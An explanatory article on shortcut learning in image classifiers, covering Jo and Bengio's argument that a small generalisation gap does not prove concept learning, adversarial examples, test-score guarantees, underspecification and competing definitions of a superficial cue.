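# Superficial cues and the generalisation gap in image classifiers

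## The puzzle and the argument it led to

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Since the early 2010s the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled examples. By the middle of that decade these networks could name the objects in new photographs with very few mistakes, yet they misclassified photographs that a person could hardly tell from the ones they got right.

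In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked how a network can label new photographs of cats and ships so well if its failures mean that it has not learned what a cat or a ship is. Their answer was that the training and test photographs share not only their subjects but also statistical regularities that correlate with the labels, and a network could score well by picking up those regularities. This answer contains two claims of unequal strength, one about what a test score can prove and one about what networks have learned.

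### Classifiers, datasets and scores

To build an image classifier, researchers usually split a dataset of labelled images at random into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to adjust the network and keep the test set out of training. The network's test accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly, and its error is the share it labels incorrectly. Because the split is random, both sets are samples from the same source, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A test on images from that source is called in-distribution, and a test on images from a different source is called out-of-distribution.

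A network can classify its training images correctly by memorising them, but then it does badly on the test set. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and a small gap is the usual sign that the network has done more than memorise.

Most of the experiments on the puzzle use one of three datasets:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplane, frog and truck. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the 10,000 test images are 1,000 random picks from each class, and the other 50,000 are for training.
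- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, consists of digits in photographs of house numbers. It goes back to Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 extra ones, which Jo and Bengio added to their training set.
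- ImageNet is much larger, and most work uses the part of it that served for a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the size of that part as 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, with 50,000 more for validation (checking a network during development) and 100,000 for the test. The images came from Flickr and other search engines. The organisers gathered the validation and test images separately from the training images, but by the same procedure.

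The networks differ too. A convolutional network passes small filters across the whole image, looking for the same local patterns at every position, and stacks many layers of these filters. This was the standard design in 2017 and the only one that Jo and Bengio tested. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that, with enough prior training, it performed very well compared with the best convolutional networks. An image-text model is trained on pictures paired with text and learns to match them. The best-known is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the dataset in question. The user supplies the category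 names as text, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the image. A finding about convolutional networks in 2017 may or may not carry over to these later designs.

### High accuracy and adversarial examples

Image classifiers were accurate on standard test sets. A 200-layer convolutional network that Jo and Bengio trained mislabelled 5.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 1.88% of the SVHN ones. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) presented its ImageNet result as the first published one to surpass humans on the challenge. The human top-5 error was 5.1%, which means that the correct label was missing from the annotator's five guesses for about one image in twenty.

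The human figure in that comparison came from a trained annotator working through 1,500 images, with 13 sample pictures of each class for reference. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar classes, such as the 120 kinds of dog, or from not knowing that a class was on the list. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

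The failures came to light in Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image *x* that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* to the pixel values that would make the network answer *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* still in the permitted range.

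Here *f* is the classifier and ‖*r*‖ measures the size of the change. They called the altered image an adversarial example. In one demonstration, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet classified altered pictures of various things as "ostrich", though the pictures looked unchanged to a person.

In the same work, one small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, labelled all its training digits correctly and missed only 1.64% of the test digits, a generalisation gap of 1.64 percentage points. But a typical change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise does much less harm. Under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, about half of the answers were still right.

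Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then found a faster method. For each pixel, it works out whether raising or lowering the value would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. On CIFAR-10, this raised one convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Researchers still study the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a picture of a panda and a near-identical one that the network labels differently.

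Szegedy and colleagues immediately asked how a network that generalises well can misclassify images that look just like those it classifies correctly. They suggested that adversarial images might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to practically every image in it, just as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any point on a line. They offered this explanation only as a possibility, and it made no reference to cues.

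Goodfellow and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion, that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts". Jo and Bengio adopted this judgement and wanted to reconcile it with the claim that deep networks generalise extremely well. Whether adversarial examples justify the judgement depends on what it means to have a concept.

### The argument in four steps

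Jo and Bengio challenged the inference that a network has learned the concepts its labels name if it classifies held-out images accurately, and almost as accurately as its training images. The inference is tempting because the small gap in accuracy seems to rule out memorisation, which leaves no obvious explanation for the right answers except that the network has learned the concepts.

Geirhos and colleagues trace the temptation to what they call the "same strategy assumption", the unspoken belief that whoever performs like a human must be working like one. They tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences of colour, which was odd, since rats have poor colour vision at best. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. With smell under control the remarkable ability was gone. (The story rests on a personal communication from a psychologist, so it is better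 as an illustration than as data.)

The counter-argument supplies something else that could produce the right answers. Jo and Bengio give it in running prose, but it comes apart into four steps:

1. The training images and the test images share cues that predict the label without being part of what makes the object that kind of thing.
2. Such cues are enough for high test accuracy.
3. A network that used only these cues would therefore pass the test with a small generalisation gap.
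4. So passing the test does not show that the network learned the concept.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows all four steps. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images accurately when they kept to this arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use their location instead of their shape.

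At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number of extra images with the same arrangement could have distinguished these rules. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails when its cue no longer predicts the label.

If the inference is meant as a strict rule, one such network is enough to refute it. But stars and moons on a blank background are of little interest in themselves, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. A defender of the inference can also make the weaker claim that high accuracy on real photographs makes it likely, though not certain, that the network learned the concept.

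The argument works against that weaker position only if its first two steps are true of real datasets, and the second step becomes a question of how much accuracy the shared cues can provide. If a network could reach at most 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the shared cues alone, a score of 95% would be evidence that it had learned something else as well, though not necessarily the concept. If the cues alone were enough to reach 95%, the score would not show whether the network had learned anything else. The toy experiment cannot settle which is true of photographs.

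Adversarial examples prompted Jo and Bengio to look for an explanation, but these appear in none of the argument's four steps. A reader who thinks adversarial examples are mere curiosities that show nothing about concepts can therefore accept the argument as it stands.

### The modest claim and the strong claim

The four steps lead to the modest conclusion that high test accuracy with a small generalisation gap does not by itself show that a network learned the concept. Because this is a claim about evidence, it would remain true even if every network now in use had learned its concepts perfectly.

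Jo and Bengio then proposed a stronger hypothesis, that current deep networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of higher-level abstractions, or concepts. Surface statistics are low-level regularities of images, such as how much of the variation in a picture is coarse and how much is fine.

Geirhos and colleagues describe two pupils taking a history exam with questions such as how many elephants Hannibal had. Bob learned the chapter by rote and does very well. Alice tried to understand the period, and her marks are no better than his. The exam therefore cannot distinguish understanding from rote learning, but it does not follow that Alice learned by rote.

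Before any experiment, Jo and Bengio's support for the strong claim was that it would explain both halves of the puzzle. A network that depends on surface statistics will do well on test images, where those statistics are still in place, and will fail on adversarial examples if, as they supposed, the tiny changes destroy the cues. That is a fair reason to take the claim seriously, but Szegedy and colleagues had a different explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues had a third, that networks respond to their input too linearly, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one. Only experiments on trained networks can determine whether the networks use the cues. Jo and Bengio made a start by filtering frequencies out of the images, after which one network's error differed by up to 28 percentage points between test sets that a person would label the same way.

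Even a large effect of this kind does not prove that a network learned surface statistics instead of concepts. It might depend heavily on surface statistics and also have learned something about the objects. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) interprets Jo and Bengio's result this way, attributing generalisation partly to the meaning of the image and partly to its surface regularities. The Morning Paper's blog summary of their work, *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to learn surface statistical regularities*, says there are "really only two ways" to explain the accuracy, concepts or shared cues, so doubt about one becomes support for the other. Jo and Bengio had introduced their own pair of possibilities with "roughly speaking", and the qualification matters because, if a network can use a mixture of the two, ruling out one explanation no longer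 proves the other.

The paper's wording shifts between these positions. Its main hypothesis is that networks have a "tendency", but elsewhere it refers to evidence that networks "are not actually learning high level abstractions", which is a much stronger claim. The paper also cautions that it is unfair to compare a network's generalisation with a person's, since people grow up seeing objects in many kinds of light, from many viewpoints and with different parts hidden.

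Geirhos and colleagues propose, as a working rule for now, that a network should never be credited with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain its performance. They adapted the rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice on interpreting animal behaviour. Under this rule, anyone who says that a network learned the concept has to prove it. A lack of such proof does not prove the strong claim, and Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that they are not denying that deep networks can acquire high-level abilities.

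## What a small gap between training and test accuracy proves

A test score measures a classifier's accuracy on a sample of images. Statistics gives exact limits on how far that score is likely to be from the classifier's accuracy on all images from the same source. These limits are tight for the usual datasets, so a high score is strong evidence of high accuracy on images from that source. But the limits are the same whether the classifier identifies ships by the ships themselves or only by the water around them.

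### Two quantities called the generalisation gap

Write *D* for the source of the images, or more exactly for the probability distribution over pairs (*x*, *y*) of an image and its correct label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a textbook chapter, separates a classifier's error on the whole population from its error on a sample. For a classifier *f*, this gives four quantities:

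- The true error is the probability that *f* mislabels a new image from *D*: err_D(*f*) = P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*).
- The training error, err_train(*f*), is the share of the training images that *f* mislabels.
- The test error, err_test(*f*), is the share of *n* held-out images from *D* that *f* mislabels.
- The generalisation gap, in these symbols, is err_test(*f*) − err_train(*f*).

Nobody can observe the true error directly, and the test error serves as an estimate of it. (Learning theorists often define the gap with the true error in place of the test error.)

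Jo and Bengio use "generalization gap" to mean the largest difference in one network's accuracy across several test sets with different image statistics. This shift gap does not depend on training accuracy. The 28 points they report are a shift gap, and a reader who misses the change of meaning will think they claim both that networks generalise extremely well and that they have an enormous generalisation gap.

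### A lookup table, a constant answer and a cue

Suppose the task is to tell ships from trucks, with equal numbers of each. The lower edge is blue in 98% of the ship pictures, because of the water, and not blue in 98% of the truck pictures. Three simple classifiers could be used for this task. A lookup table stores every training image with its label and tosses a coin for any other image. A constant classifier always answers "ship". A blue-edge rule answers "ship" if the lower edge is blue and "truck" otherwise.

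The last column of the table gives the classifiers' accuracy on pictures with the cue reversed, where 98% of the trucks but only 2% of the ships have a blue lower edge. Someone could produce such a set by photographing ships in dry dock and trucks from across a river.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Expected test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Accuracy with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
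| Lookup table | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| Always "ship" | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Blue-edge rule | 98% | 98% | 0 | 2% |

The gap between training and test accuracy shows that the lookup table got its perfect training score entirely from memory. But the constant classifier has no gap and is useless, so a small gap doesn't show that a classifier is useful unless its accuracy is also high. The blue-edge rule has a small gap and high accuracy, but its shift gap is 96 points.

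The test accuracy alone is enough to reject the lookup table, which scores 50% on new images. A network with 100% accuracy in training and 95% on the test is better at labelling new images than one with 90% on both, although its gap is larger. The gap is useful mainly as a diagnosis, since it indicates how much of the training accuracy carries over to new images.

### The guarantee behind a test score

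Suppose that researchers finish a classifier before they draw the test images. For each of the *n* test images, they write down 1 if the classifier mislabels it and 0 if not. These numbers are independent of each other, each has the true error as its expected value, and their average is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits the chance that such an average strays from its expected value by *t* or more:

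P(|err_test(*f*) − err_D(*f*)| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side should equal 0.05. Solving for *t*, as *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) does for any level of confidence, gives

*t* = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)) ≈ √(3.69 / (2*n*)).

With 10,000 test images, as in CIFAR-10, *t* is 0.0136. So, with 95% confidence, the measured accuracy and the true accuracy differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points.

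These margins are wider than most good classifiers need, because the inequality has to hold for every classifier, however bad. If the true error is 5%, the standard deviation of the test error over 10,000 images is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 points, and the test accuracy will usually be within half a point of the true accuracy.

The same calculation does not work for the training error, because the training images helped to determine the classifier. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains this using "bad" datasets, samples on which a classifier's error is far from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality shows that bad datasets are rare for any one classifier, but every training set could still be bad for the classifier trained on it. This happens with lookup tables, which label every image in their training set correctly and guess on all others.

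The guarantee covers only further images from *D*, the source of the test images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the guarantee is only about aggregate performance, a network could mislabel every picture of some kind that makes up 1% of *D* and still score 99%.

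### Duplicates and repeated use of one test set

The derivation also assumed that the test images were fresh. Real test sets violate this assumption in at least two ways, both well-known reasons to distrust a score.

The gap may be small because the training set contains copies of test images, which a network can memorise. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such copies in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes. They trained a small network, used its internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image, and had one annotator inspect the pairs. About 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate in the training set, usually the same photograph with a change of colour, position or scale. A 110-layer network classified all the duplicated CIFAR-10 test images correctly,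 but mislabelled 5.3% of the full test set.

Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the collection that both datasets came from. Across six networks, the average error rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100, and the networks' ranking hardly changed. Even these increases may overstate the effect of the duplicates. The 110-layer network made 51 more errors on the new CIFAR-10 test set, which differs from the old one in only about 325 images, so it must have missed at least 15% of the replacements. That is about three times its usual error rate, which suggests that the new images were harder than average. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) checked the training data of very large networks for copies of test images and found that near-duplicates barely affected its results.

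The other problem is that researchers reuse test sets. They have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). If they had chosen all their classifiers in advance, this would add little error. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is 1.4 points for a single classifier and 2.3 points for 1,000 classifiers at once. But researchers use the scores to design the next network. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied this kind of process, in which each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). In the worst case, an analyst can overfit to a test set after using it relatively few times.

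Substantial overfitting to a reused test set seems to be rare. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants repeatedly checked their scores on one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Results on newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support the same conclusion, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests a reason. Networks for the same task tend to give similar answers, so trying a thousand of them is much less likely to produce a lucky score than trying a thousand unrelated rules.

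Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing a network's settings on the test set inflates its score. They trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with 30 random splits of the data for each and 30 candidate settings per split. They chose the best settings either by accuracy on a separate validation set, which is the proper method, or by accuracy on the test set. Using the test set inflated each network's average score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points and left the ranking unchanged. In almost half of the runs, the two methods picked the same settings. The experiment covers a single random search at a time, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not measure the cumulative effect of a whole field tuning its networks to the same images for years.

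Duplicates and test-set reuse can make a network look more accurate on its own source than it is, apparently by a small amount in the cases researchers have measured. Neither explains the blue-edge rule's score, which would still be about 98% on a new test set from the same source with no duplicates, and would correctly measure the rule's accuracy on that source.

### Rules that agree on almost every image

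Let a concept rule label every image in *D* correctly, and let a cue rule disagree with it on a fraction *e* of those images. The chance that a single test image reveals no disagreement is 1 − *e*. Since the test images are independent, the chance that *n* of them reveal none is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If the two rules disagree on one image in 10,000, the probability that a test set of 10,000 images contains no disagreement is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Both rules then score 100%, and no analysis of their answers could tell them apart. A researcher would need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that a classifier with true error *e* has a probability of at most exp(−*en*) of making no mistakes on *n* examples.

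Finding one disagreement would be only weak evidence of what a network has learned. Networks make mistakes for many reasons, and one wrong answer in 10,000 could come from a network that follows a cue rule or from one that has learned the concept well but made a single error.

The blue-edge rule is wrong far more often, on 2% of images, so a test set of 10,000 contains about 200 pictures that it misclassifies, such as ships in dock. Someone who suspects the blue edge can score these 200 separately. The rule gets all of them wrong, while a network that recognises ships by their hulls should get most of them right. D'Amour and colleagues call this a stratified evaluation. It needs no images from a new source, but someone must first think of the cue.

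The overall score doesn't show this difference and can even be higher for the wrong classifier. Suppose a rule based on the shape of the hull classifies 95% of pictures correctly, whatever the surroundings. It scores three percentage points lower than the blue-edge rule on the ordinary test, but 93 points higher on the pictures with the cue reversed.

In the star-and-moon task, *e* is zero for position and shape, so sorting the test images cannot help because there are no exceptions to find. Geirhos and colleagues therefore had to change the source, using 2,000 new pictures with the shapes at random positions. A fully connected network, which has a separate adjustable number for every pixel position, fell to chance on these, scoring 51.0%. A convolutional network trained on the same 4,000 pictures still scored 100% on the new ones.

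The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same researchers, concludes that there is "no reason to expect the neural network to prefer one" of the two solutions. The pictures provide no such reason, but a network's design can, as the convolutional network illustrates. Its perfect score on the rearranged pictures does not prove that it used shape, since counting white pixels would have worked just as well wherever the shapes were. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed another test, with shapes of varied sizes, to rule this out.

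### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

The example of the stars and moons doesn't show whether anything similar happens with large networks and real photographs. D'Amour and colleagues looked for it there and called it "underspecification". A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with about the same accuracy on held-out data. These classifiers can behave differently on other data, but the procedure selects for accuracy on data from the training source, so its choice among them is arbitrary.

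D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, the number of infections grows at a rate that depends only on the difference between how fast the disease spreads and how fast people recover. Many pairs of values give the same difference and fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. It is obvious what the data leave undetermined in this model but not in a neural network, so the researchers had to find out by training the same network many times.

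Researchers trained a standard 50-layer convolutional network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary ImageNet validation images, the 50 networks had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

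Even on the ordinary images, two of the networks picked at random gave different answers about 16% of the time, although their total scores were almost the same. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed about half the time.

All 50 networks lost about 56 points on the pixelated images, where their average accuracy was 19.7%. The differences among them are small next to that loss, so the experiment does not show that the random seed explains why networks fail on unusual images. Nor does it reveal which features any of them used. It does show that their test score did not determine what they had learned, because networks with the same design, training images and test score behaved measurably differently on other images. The effect also appears in newer, more accurate networks. Thirty versions of a much larger network from the *Big Transfer*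 project averaged 86.2% on ordinary images but varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, again many times their variation on the ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a classifier needs the cue to get the best possible score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the picture does not show, a classifier that ignored the ink would have lost accuracy on the test. Similarly, a classifier would need the blue edge in the ship task if some ships were too blurred to recognise by their hulls. But they argue that in many perception problems the relevant features of the input are enough to recover the label with high certainty. A classifier that ignored every superficial cue could then also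 get the best possible score, and the only problem is that training may return one that relies on such cues instead.

This matters in practice when a network is used on images from a different source than its test set. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The researchers then tested all ten on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Performance varied more between the networks on these photographs than on the standard test set. Some of the difference could be due to chance, because there were only 287 of these photographs, against 3,712 in the standard set, and small samples vary more. But chance was unlikely to explain the whole difference (p = 0.007 in a statistical test). For two of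 the ten networks, the researchers also compared the predicted risk of disease with how often patients actually had it. This comparison gave almost identical results for both networks on the four familiar types of camera, but clearly different results on the new one.

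## What makes a cue superficial

The blue edge in the ship pictures was an easy case, because nobody thinks that water is part of a ship. A zebra's stripes are a harder case, because a network can learn to detect them without learning anything about the animal's shape, but they are also the first thing most people would mention when describing a zebra. Whether stripes are a superficial cue depends on what "superficial" means, and researchers have used at least four criteria.

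### Four criteria

A cue that predicts the label might count as superficial because:

- a person does not need it to recognise the object (the recognition criterion);
- it is not part of what makes the object that kind of thing (the definition criterion);
- its link to the label breaks when the images come from a different source (the new-source criterion);
- it is easy for the network to learn (the ease criterion).

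Jo and Bengio do not define "superficial cue", but their filtering experiments rest on the recognition criterion. They hold that if people can recognise the objects in the filtered pictures almost as well as in the originals, the two sets are guaranteed to share the same high-level concepts. The criterion identifies cues that people can do without, but people may still use those cues. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, although their accuracy drops much less than a network's when the surroundings are missing.

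In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object's definition, and "spurious" if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in pictures of band aids. For each ImageNet class, they picked the five internal features of a network that contributed most to that class. They showed crowd workers the images that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted. Five workers judged whether the region belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and labelled 4,370 features core and 630 spurious. At least one of the five features was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 classes.

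Geirhos and colleagues use the new-source criterion in their definition of a shortcut. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a rule that identifies sailing boats by the presence of water, which will miss a boat on a trailer. The ease criterion rarely appears alone. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) combines it with the definition criterion, describing the cues one classifier used for horses as simple, easy to learn and not part of the animal.

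Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the objections to such cues in 287 papers. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the cue does not generalise to unseen data, and in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task. Social harm was cited in 28% and a difference from how humans do the task in 18%, with some papers giving several reasons. Only 12 papers used a causal definition, although in statistics a spurious correlation is one that is not causal.

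The argument that a small generalisation gap does not prove concept learning depends on the definition criterion. Its conclusion is about concepts, so the cues in its first step have to lie outside the concept. Under the ease criterion, the conclusion would not follow, because an easy cue could be what defines the class. However, experimenters cannot test a definition directly, as they can test whether people still recognise a picture or whether a cue still works on new images.

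### Cases where the criteria disagree

In the table, "yes" means that the cue is superficial under the criterion. The answers are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Cue | Recognition | Definition | New source | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's stripes | No | No | Depends on the source | Yes |
| Mesh of a window screen | No | No | Depends on the source | Yes |
| Red of a strawberry | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in black-and-white pictures | Probably |
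| Water behind a ship | Yes | Yes | Yes, on land | Depends on the classifier |
| Photographer's tag on a horse picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compression traces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The photographer's tag is superficial under every criterion, but the criteria give different results for a strawberry's colour. People recognise a strawberry in a black-and-white photograph, so its colour is superficial under the recognition criterion, even though red is characteristic of ripe strawberries. By Singla and Feizi's wording, red is not a core feature either, because unripe strawberries are not red and so the colour is not "always" part of the object. Their procedure would probably classify red as core, because workers judged where a feature was, and the red is on the fruit. The example also casts doubt on Jo and Bengio's guarantee, since an alteration can leave an object recognisable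 and still remove something that belongs to the concept.

Compression traces are the faint patterns that a format such as JPEG leaves in a picture. If most pictures of one class came from a website that compresses heavily, these traces would predict the label. People can barely see them, so it's hard to guess how easily a network would learn them. Singla and Feizi's workers could not have identified them, because the method relies on highlighting a region and the traces cover the whole picture.

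How easily a cue is learned depends partly on the classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* compared a deep network with an older type of classifier on photographs of boats. The older classifier relied mainly on water at the bottom of the picture, while the deep network used the outline of the boat.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) report that their network, trained on ten ImageNet classes, confidently classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra. They concluded that it used texture and ignored almost all of the animal's shape. But none of the ten labels fitted a person or clothing, and "zebra" was an understandable choice from a list whose other labels included "ox" and "airliner". They also showed the network 70 pictures of horses, in styles such as paintings and sketches, and counted "zebra" as the correct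 answer because the two animals have similar shapes. The network gave that answer for only two of them. The unfamiliar styles explain some of this, as its average accuracy over all ten classes was only 37%. More importantly, anyone who thinks that stripes are part of being a zebra will not consider it a mistake to classify a horse as something else.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) lists window screen as the class with the strongest shortcut among the 1,000 in ImageNet, because networks recognised window screens better from a small part of the image information than from full pictures. Yet the mesh is nearly the whole object. The paper identifies a shortcut when a few spatial frequencies are enough for the right answer. This test is close to the ease criterion, and it cannot show whether those frequencies carry something accidental or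 the object itself.

In the same study, networks did better on the classes with texture-like shortcuts than on the others when tested on newly collected photographs and on blurred or noisy ones, but worse when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys. Whether a cue meets the new-source criterion can therefore depend on which new images researchers choose, so the criterion needs to name the source. Bell and Wang argue more generally that no rule works on every conceivable source, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make every correlation spurious. Yet researchers rarely specify which sources they mean.

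### Memorised images, random noise and adversarial changes

Unlike a memorised image, a superficial cue also works on new images from the training source. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "overfitting features" for features that give the right answers only on the training images, and a lookup table has only features of this kind.

Random noise, such as the grain in a dark photograph, normally carries no information about the label, so it cannot raise test accuracy. But noise can become a cue by accident. If one camera took all the ship pictures and another took all the truck pictures, a difference in grain would predict the label on the test images too.

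An attacker adds an adversarial perturbation to an image, so it is not a property of the original dataset. Geirhos and colleagues nonetheless share Jo and Bengio's view that such changes work at least partly by disrupting the cues that networks use. This cannot be true of every superficial cue, because tiny changes cannot remove coarse ones such as a large tag or a strip of blue water. In the 2025 study of ImageNet shortcuts, networks under adversarial attack were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on the rest. Those classes were also easier without an attack, so the result is only weak evidence that the shortcuts protected them, but it does count against equating "superficial" with "easily disrupted".

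### The formal definition of 2026

Researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut, according to Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They identify three definitions in earlier work: a feature that fails on data from a new source, one whose correlation with the label is not causal, or one that adversarial changes easily disrupt. They argue that all three describe features that are easy to learn but incorrect, because a network that learned only those features could not solve the task in general.

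Their own definition covers tasks with two classes. A feature is a property that takes exactly two values, such as red and green. A core feature divides the images exactly as the true labels do, so that two images share its value if and only if they share a label. Whether a feature α is a shortcut depends on a second feature β and on a particular network. Take all pairs of images that differ in α but agree in β, and calculate

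*S*_α = (share of pairs to which the network gives the same answer) − (share of pairs with the same true label).

*S*_β is the same quantity for pairs that differ in β but agree in α. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if *S*_α < *S*_β, and the size of the shortcut bias is (*S*_β − *S*_α)/2.

In the task with ships and trucks, let α be the blue edge and β the hull, and suppose that every ship shows a hull and no truck does. The blue-edge rule classifies two ships differently if only one has a blue edge, so *S*_α = 0 − 1 = −1. It classifies a ship and a truck with the same edge alike, so *S*_β = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the largest possible value. A rule that uses only the hull scores 0 on both quantities and has no bias.

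Li and colleagues prove that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to another feature. If α is core, pairs that differ in α always have different labels, so *S*_α cannot be negative. Pairs that agree in α always have the same label, so *S*_β cannot be positive.

They also prove that, if a core feature exists, any network with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. From this they infer that existing models almost inevitably face the risk of shortcut learning. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the network's own answer counts as a feature, so a network that misclassified a single picture, for whatever reason, would have its own answer as a shortcut with a bias of 1. A classifier that always answers "ship" uses no feature at all, but its *S*_α is 0 and its *S*_β is 1, so the definition makes the blue edge a shortcut with a bias of 0.5.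 The formula therefore also picks up errors that have nothing to do with a cue. Ease of learning affects it only through the behaviour of the trained network.

In the stars and moons example, position and shape always agree in pictures from the training source, so there are no pairs from which to calculate either quantity. Both features also meet the definition of a core feature. To classify position as a shortcut, someone has to add pictures in which the two conflict and decide that shape determines the correct label.

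### The objection from human preference

One could object that calling a cue "superficial" only records what people happen to prefer. Training labels name each picture but don't include the reason for the name. If the water and the hull both predict "ship", nothing in the training data marks either as the wrong cue.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a network could not infer it from the stars and moons. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) makes the same point about a dataset in which roughly a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark: the model "has no way of knowing" that the watermark would be undesirable in later use. Bell and Wang go further and conclude that a correlation is rarely spurious because of a property of the data, and more often because of what the developer or user intends.

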